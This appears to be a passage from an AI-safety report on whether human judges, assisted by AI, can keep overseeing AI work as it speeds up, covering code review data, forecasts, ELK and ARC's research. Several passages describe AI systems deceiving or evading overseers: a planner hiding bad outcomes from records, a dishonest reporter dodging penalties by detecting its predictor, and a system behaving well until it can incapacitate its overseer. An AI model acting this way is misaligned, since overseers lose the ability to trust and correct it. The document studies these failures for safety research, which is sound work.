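Suppose a job takes eight hours of work and one hour of judging. If AI does the work 10 times faster, the whole job gets 5 times faster, but if AI does it 100 times faster, the whole job gets only 8.3 times faster. The speedup can't exceed 9 times while the judging still takes an hour. A rival who uses the faster AI and skips the judging finishes the job more than 100 times faster than before.

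Software companies are already meeting this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. By April 2026, the average developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

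The firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

If all these figures start from the same baseline, then for every 100 changes before, there are now 310. The number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 99. The number that get a written comment has also risen, from 39 to about 65, but the growth in reviewers would explain most of that increase. People were doing roughly as much careful reviewing as before, while the amount of code had grown much larger.

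The decline in human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Reviewers there were looking for ordinary mistakes, so a low rate of reversals is little evidence of how well they would catch a system that had learned to hide something.

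Organisations that develop AI seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI authorship than for other changes. The number of comments people wrote per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change.

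Reviewers can use AI to keep up, much as they would under amplification. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments for them to check, while 13–23% let it comment on its own. Almost all respondents had some experience reviewing with AI, so these figures may be too high for developers in general.

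Judges can also spend more time on the actions that matter most. In the earlier calculation, suppose 5% of the work gets a full hour of judging and the rest gets three minutes. The average falls to about six minutes, and the limit on the overall speed-up rises from 9 to about 92. A careful developer could then stay fairly close to a careless one in speed. The difficulty is choosing the 5%, because a harmful action that looks routine would get only three minutes.

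### What forecasts and track records can recover

Using forecasts to break ties recovers some of the performance lost by relying on judges, and the amount recovered depends on the length of the shortlist. Suppose there are 1,000 actions to choose from, and each action's value is the sum of two independent parts, one that the judge can assess perfectly and one that appears only in the forecast. Both parts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

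A judge who ignores the forecasts picks an action worth about 3.2 on average. Searching for the action with the best forecast finds one worth about 4.6. If the judge shortlists the ten actions that look best and the forecasts are used to choose among them, the chosen action is worth about 4.3, which recovers roughly three-quarters of the difference.

The shortlist is also much safer. Suppose, as before, that one action in 1,000 falsifies its forecast reading, is worth 0 on average and looks no better or worse to the judge than any other. The shortlist has a 1% chance of including at least one such action, so its expected value hardly changes. The full search has a 63% chance, and its expected value falls to about 1.7.

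These figures overstate how much tie-breaking helps, because they assume that the judge's scores don't depend on what only the forecast reveals. Real judges tend to give lower scores to plans they can't follow. The hospital's judge gave C a 3, so it would never have made a sensible shortlist. Tie-breaking improves the choice among plans that people already find acceptable, but the objection is mostly about plans they would reject.

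A track record might help with those. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Similarly, a judge could approve an opaque program for reading scans. If it makes no serious errors on 3,000 test scans, and later scans are similar, the hospital can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. The judge would understand the reason for using the program without understanding how it works. The program could also pass difficult cases to a person. Uesato and colleagues found that letting a model decline 30% of mathematics problems cut its error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%.

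Approving an opaque planner in this way is harder to justify. Suppose a planner has written 20 discharge protocols, and all of them reduced readmissions. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. If the successes come from the hospital's own records, a planner that hid readmissions from those records would also appear to succeed every time. And if the hospital chose this planner because it had the best record of several, the hospital has run a small search over measured results.

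A judge could still give the planner some credit on protocols much like its earlier ones if the hospital had confirmed the planner's earlier successes by phoning patients. When the planner proposes something new, such as a protocol that moves patients to where the hospital can't observe them, the judge has no relevant record and should ask for a trial first.

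## Whether the approach lasts past transformative AI

A planner's track record helps a judge least when a proposal is very different from the planner's earlier ones, and more capable systems will make more such proposals. Judges can also improve with practice and better assistants, but an AI may eventually propose actions that they can't assess however much help they get. The approach could still be worth using until then, though whether that is long enough depends on what has to happen first.

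### Three claims about how long it will work

Suppose one could measure AI capability on a single scale. Let T be the level of transformative AI, h the level at which AI can do most of the work of finding a better safety method, and b the level at which assisted judges can no longer tell good proposals from dangerous ones. Someone who expects judging to last long enough could mean any of these claims:

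- It suffices until transformative AI, so b is at least T.
- It suffices until AI has helped to find a replacement, so b is far enough above h for the research to finish in time.
- It suffices indefinitely, so judges never reach a level b at which they fail.

Human judgment of AI actions could last until transformative AI and still fail before a replacement is ready. AI might transform the economy by running factories and writing software while remaining poor at research on its own safety. Humans might then lose the ability to judge its actions before it became good enough at that research to help develop a replacement.

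Ought comes closest to the claim about transformative AI, since it thinks largely process-based systems would probably be enough at that time. It considers a model most dangerous when it can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to a new branch of science that people can't follow, and less dangerous when it knows only a few facts they don't. Reducing opaque computation and memory therefore helps even if some remains. But Ought imagines AI systems coming to do most of the world's economically valuable work over a transition that could take two decades or five, so a method that works early in the transition may no longer work by the end.

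Uesato thinks there is a good chance that combining well-scoped outcome predictors with assisted judges will remain competitive for a very long time, past the onset of transformative AI, though he doesn't expect it to scale indefinitely. He defers the argument for this view.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines a company that expects to build transformative AI within about a year and has to work with roughly the methods of the day. His hopes include limiting what the first systems can do, having AI systems check one another, and studying their internal workings. The company would then use those systems to help find a replacement for these methods and make stronger systems safe.

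None of these people claims that judges will be able to judge reliably forever. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay about his decision to lead the organisation again, Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about methods for monitoring and restraining AI systems typically expect them to fail once humans with untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. In a debate, this would mean that the opponent correctly identifies the sabotage but the judge can't tell the warning from a false alarm.

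### Why ARC wants a method for the worst case

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wrote that people who expect AI safety to work out in practice often believe eliciting latent knowledge will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. A model trained on questions that people can check may keep answering honestly when they can't, or research on models' internal workings may provide another method.

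Others think the problem will become serious only with superintelligent systems. Until then, developers could train weaker systems using debate or similar methods that break tasks into pieces people understand. Those systems would help the world reach a more stable position, for example by solving the remaining safety problems. The plan to have judges choose actions for now and switch to something better later depends on this hope.

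Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who was content to leave the problem unsolved forever. They imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania that may make tiny drones meant to kill everyone, and people having no way to find out whether it does. People in that position could only trust their AI systems or engage in a perpetual arms race against them.

ARC prefers a method that would work however training happened to shape the model. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a method would matter most if AI progressed quickly or people failed to coordinate. They look for one by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a model and a breaker describes a plausible situation where that training would produce a dishonest model. The builder then has to change the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely.

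The breaker can defeat a proposal under these rules without showing that it would fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methodology may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Assisted judgement could be one of those strategies. If real models use concepts that people can learn, judges may be able to evaluate their actions well enough for decades, even though they would fail in the worst case.

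Christiano's more recent estimates are about what will actually happen. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, where "break down" means that nobody could use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. Those methods include much besides judges and debate, so the figure is not an estimate of b. He also stresses that the other 70–80% isn't safe, since developers could still misapply methods that would work.

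One commenter on the essay doubted that current methods had ever worked well enough to be described as breaking down. The commenter thought most of what developers call alignment is adjusting the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and saw little sign that this would control a superintelligent system. Christiano answered that he counted such adjustments among the existing methods, and that developers could push them much further than they had. The two disagreed about how much that would help.

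### When models learn what people can't

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues argue against relying on judges even if amplification and debate both work as intended and AI assistants investigate the world and honestly explain everything they find. Under these assumptions, the judges in the report's vault example know far more than any present-day guard.

They could still know less than the vault's predictor. Training adjusts the predictor's numbers in whatever direction improves its forecasts, while people learn through experiments, arguments and explanations. We have no reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge at the same cost. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A future version that also explained why each protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicted the shape.

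In the vault example, suppose the predictor has learned that a certain pattern of harmless-looking signals corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in transistors that no physicist has discovered. A judge who doesn't know about the effect has no reason to object to a plan that sends those signals. Better assistants might eventually discover it, but a company that had to pay for that discovery first could lose to one that didn't.

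This argument is weaker for a judge who only has to rate actions, because the judge needs only as much of what the predictor has learned as would change the rating. Christiano and colleagues also mention a hope, which fits the approach closely, that developers might use opaque training only for well-scoped models and never train one with an incomprehensible picture of how everything fits together. They set this hope aside because they focus on the worst case, and because it raises subtle questions about how narrow the models must be and how people would combine them.

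A small model trained on hospital records has had little opportunity to learn about cameras, auditors or the judge. A general model trained on much of the internet has learned about all of them, and asking it only about readmissions doesn't limit what it knows.

How much judges will understand also depends on how well they can follow a model's reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This leaves judges with less evidence about the reasons behind a proposal, just as proposals become harder to assess. A report about one model doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that better models will produce clearer explanations.

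A mathematician judging an AI's work can trust a theorem without following its proof if the AI writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Proofs written in ordinary prose still need expert readers. If each proof took two weeks to read, one expert would need almost four years to read 100 of them.

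A proof checker is close to an ideal well-scoped observable because it is fast, needs little compute and is very hard to fool. Software developers can use similar checks for some properties of programs. The hospital can't, because nobody knows how to write "this protocol is good for patients" as a formal statement. Machine checking could therefore keep the approach working much longer in some fields but make almost no difference in others.

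### Plans unlike any in training

A judge may also face a plan with no close precedent. In December 2022 Christiano discussed this problem with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company. Christiano described a planning AI whose developers pick some of its decisions at random, evaluate them with the help of supervisor AIs, and reward the planner based on those evaluations. If the evaluations are good enough, an action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably earn a low reward.

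Alfour pointed out that the planner would eventually have to propose complicated and possibly dangerous plans to get the world through the riskiest period of AI development. Developers couldn't safely practise on such plans, so he saw no reason to expect the supervisors' judgement to carry over to them.

Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would carry over if the supervisor's did not. In his design, both are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. For instance, if the planner proposes using a calculator, the supervisor can give that step a low rating because it looks risky. If the planner uses the calculator anyway, both receive the result. Alfour suggested several ways a planner might gain new abilities, but Christiano thought none explained why the supervisor would fall behind.

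This is a good reply to the worry that supervisors will be too ignorant, but a weaker one to the worry that they will fail to report what they have learned. The supervisor's training rewards answers that assisted people consider accurate. If everyone at the hospital wrongly believed that the care homes sent relapsing patients back, a supervisor that agreed would receive a higher reward than one that corrected them. Christiano recognised this gap and told Alfour that his own research was about planners that implicitly understand something their supervisors don't use when answering.

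Alfour also worried that a planner with tools might change as enormously as humans did after they invented language, for example if it kept notes on the internet or discovered new ways of working. Christiano thought that supervisors should consider such effects when they rate plans, and reject any that would create something uncontrollable. But he agreed that a model with even pencil and paper could reason in ways that the model alone could not. Together they could deliberately disempower people without the model's internal activity representing that aim. Probes that read only the model would miss the aim, so judges would have to examine the notes and tools as well.

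Christiano and Alfour disagreed about whether people would notice in time that supervision was failing. Christiano expected laboratory demonstrations in which an AI behaved well until it could incapacitate its overseer, and then did so on its first attempt. He thought these demonstrations would persuade the leading developers to slow down. Alfour expected demonstrations to be unconvincing, and thought a real system would wait to act until it was likely to succeed.

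Christiano identified a further difficulty with such tests. Training with human evaluators may remove the bad behaviour that humans can catch and leave the behaviour that only a better judge would notice. A system could then pass every test up to human level and fail above it, so years of good results from judges would be weak evidence that b was still far away.

### Handing the research to AI

If judging is only a temporary measure, someone has to find a replacement while judging still works. AI systems could do much of that research, but judges would have to decide which results to trust. Like other long-term proposals, these would be difficult to judge, because an idea for controlling superintelligent systems can look sound for years before anyone builds a system that would test it.

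*Returning to ARC* gives several reasons to expect less from AIs that do research than their speed suggests. Christiano thinks their conceptual work may remain "slop", designed to look good in the short term. If a problem requires a long series of discoveries, many copies working in parallel can't always solve it in a month. People may also be slow to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas, and they will be dealing with urgent threats at the same time.

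The part of the research that only people can do limits its speed, just as judging limits the speed of other work. Suppose a replacement would take a human team ten years, and AI can do 80% of the work 20 times faster. The project then takes

10 × (0.8/20 + 0.2) = 2.4 years,

of which people account for two. Making the AI infinitely fast would save less than five months. If people had already done half of their share, the project would take 1.4 years.

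Christiano and colleagues used a similar argument in 2021 to justify starting early. They argued that early work helps show whether the problem is solvable and makes it easier to delegate the rest to AI systems that are good at some parts of research but need close supervision on others. ARC is following this advice by using AI extensively in its technical work and recruiting an engineer to automate more of it.

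Some of ARC's current work suits AI researchers well. The Alignment Research Center is trying to do better than random sampling at understanding what neural networks produce. If a network does something with probability q, and researchers estimate q from n random runs, the typical error as a fraction of q is

√((1 − q)/(qn)).

Estimating the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs. An AI researcher might propose a way to get equally accurate estimates with less computation by analysing the network directly. Anyone could test that claim on small networks within days by comparing the estimates with the results of a very large sample of runs.

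No test can show within days whether such a method would make a superintelligent system safe. Judges could therefore hand over much of the engineering and mathematics quite early and still have to assess the central argument themselves, and that argument may well belong to the slow 20%.

### What would replace the approach

The most direct replacement would give people the knowledge that their judges lack. Imitative generalisation tries to do this by searching for the information that would let people predict as well as the model does. Christiano and colleagues describe a search over changes to people's understanding of the world. A helper model learns how a person with AI assistance would predict after adopting each change, so nobody has to study every candidate. One way to write the search is

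z* = argmax over z of [log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)],

where z is a proposed change, such as a set of notes, and P(z) is how plausible people find it beforehand. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people using the notes would give to what actually happened in case i.

With invented scores, a search for notes on hospital readmissions might compare these candidates:

| Notes | Plausibility | Fit to 1,000 patients | Total |
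|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients come back more often | −2 | −300 | −302 |
| Patients sent home before a weekend come back more often, because pharmacies close | −5 | −285 | −290 |
| Fifty pages of numbers that match no familiar idea | −30 | −240 | −270 |

The pages of numbers score higher overall despite being so implausible. Data from more patients would increase their advantage, because their better fit is counted for every patient and their implausibility only once. People could use the numbers to forecast readmissions accurately without being able to find anything in them that corresponds to a care home.

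Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents the world as containing. The best model of the vault might not include "diamond" or "robber". They compare the situation to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. Working out the rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might find themselves in it within a few years, once they had the right translation.

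Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right translation, and finding one means solving ELK. Imitative generalisation is therefore not a separate fallback if ELK fails in the worst case. It could still help in milder cases where the best notes use mostly familiar ideas.

The main obstacle to ELK is still the reporter that gives whatever answer people would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter that works with many different predictors. A reporter that imitates people needs only the predicted video, so it should work with any predictor, while an honest one has to interpret a particular predictor's internal workings. But the dishonest reporter could check which predictor it was attached to and give inconsistent answers when attached to any other, to avoid the penalty.

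Entrants in ARC's 2022 contest tried to close such loopholes. Two proposed penalising a reporter if a simple change would make it work with many predictors. Some proposals tried to detect a hidden model of human beliefs by checking whether the reporter made human answers easier to predict. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could defeat that check by scrambling the hidden model so thoroughly that unscrambling it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. ARC awarded 32 main prizes but did not regard any of the proposed methods as a solution.

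The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved its research towards explaining how networks work. It published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it called central to its approach to ELK at the time. People commonly make this presumption when they estimate, treating two events as unrelated until they find a connection. If two cameras each fail on 1% of days, they would expect both to fail on 0.01% of days, and would revise that figure if they learned that the cameras share a power cable. Precise rules for such estimates could help explain a network that is far too complicated for a proof.

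*Returning to ARC* sets out ARC's current plan, which is to find explanations for a model's behaviour in training, use them to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and train against the bad behaviour they reveal. Christiano says that this depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every pattern a computation produces has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. ARC needs the second bet to hold for explaining large models to be practical.

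The explanations wouldn't have to be readable. Asked how ARC's methods would apply to a chess program, Christiano said that they would produce a lower estimate of its chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying to win, but never a statement that it wasn't trying. For a more dangerous system, people could ask how likely it was that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply if the system began trying to take over.

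Such an estimate forecasts a measurement, so tampering can make it misleading too. If the system took over so completely that the investigation found nothing, an accurate forecast of its findings would still be reassuring. Christiano acknowledges this and thinks ARC would eventually have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations. He still expects that good answers to questions about investigations would give people most of what they need.

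ARC is a long way from explaining a large model. Christiano says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies, and that explaining those in a collection called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. One network in the collection has only 432 parameters. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem that a model's secret plans may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave them out. ARC would need a method that reliably covers secret plans without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied there that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

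In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that solving ELK in the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance that a major advance would come within a year. In 2026 he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. These estimates measure different things, since a problem may be solvable without anyone solving it in time. The later one matters more for planning, and it means that people who adopt assisted judgement as a temporary measure can't count on ELK to replace it.

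### Agreements to slow down

A safe method has to be competitive because some developers would otherwise use an unsafe one that worked better. These developers could relax the requirement by agreeing to delay the most capable systems or to rule out particular ways of building them.

A delay gives a more expensive method time to catch up. Suppose the cost of building a system with a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the safer version costs c times as much as the unsafe one. The safer version then reaches any level

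ln c / ln g

years later. If g is 3, the delays needed are:

| Cost of the safer system compared with the unsafe one | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 4 months |
| 3 times | 1 year |
| 9 times | 2 years |
| 81 times | 4 years |

In 2022 Christiano expected concern about AI to cause a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. In 2026 he still expects months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of danger, and less likely than not. At the table's invented rate, a delay of one to two years would allow the safer system to cost three to nine times as much.

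This calculation assumes that judges can recognise a good action if they get enough help from their assistants. If they can't, extra time to build the same system won't make it competitive, but people might use that time to improve the assistants or learn the science that the judges were missing.

Developers could instead agree not to search over predicted results for the most dangerous kinds of decision. They would need to keep up only with rivals who obeyed the same rule. In discussions of the ELK report, its supporters accepted that a less capable but more understandable model might be good enough if the loss was small and people coordinated. ARC wants a method that doesn't depend on such coordination. Ought suggests that future norms and laws, perhaps similar to existing rules on the transparency of algorithms, might favour process-based systems.

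Inspectors would have trouble enforcing such a rule. A company could keep its judges but widen the margin within which forecasts break ties, or select among its models using last month's figures. Either would bring back selection on results without obviously changing the system. A delay may be easier to check if inspectors can monitor large training runs, but a single capable developer outside the agreement would renew the pressure on everyone else.

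Delay also helps with the handover to AI researchers if it holds AI at a level where AI can do useful safety research and judges can still assess it. In the earlier example, a two-year pause would be too short for the 2.4-year project unless people had done half of their share of the work beforehand.
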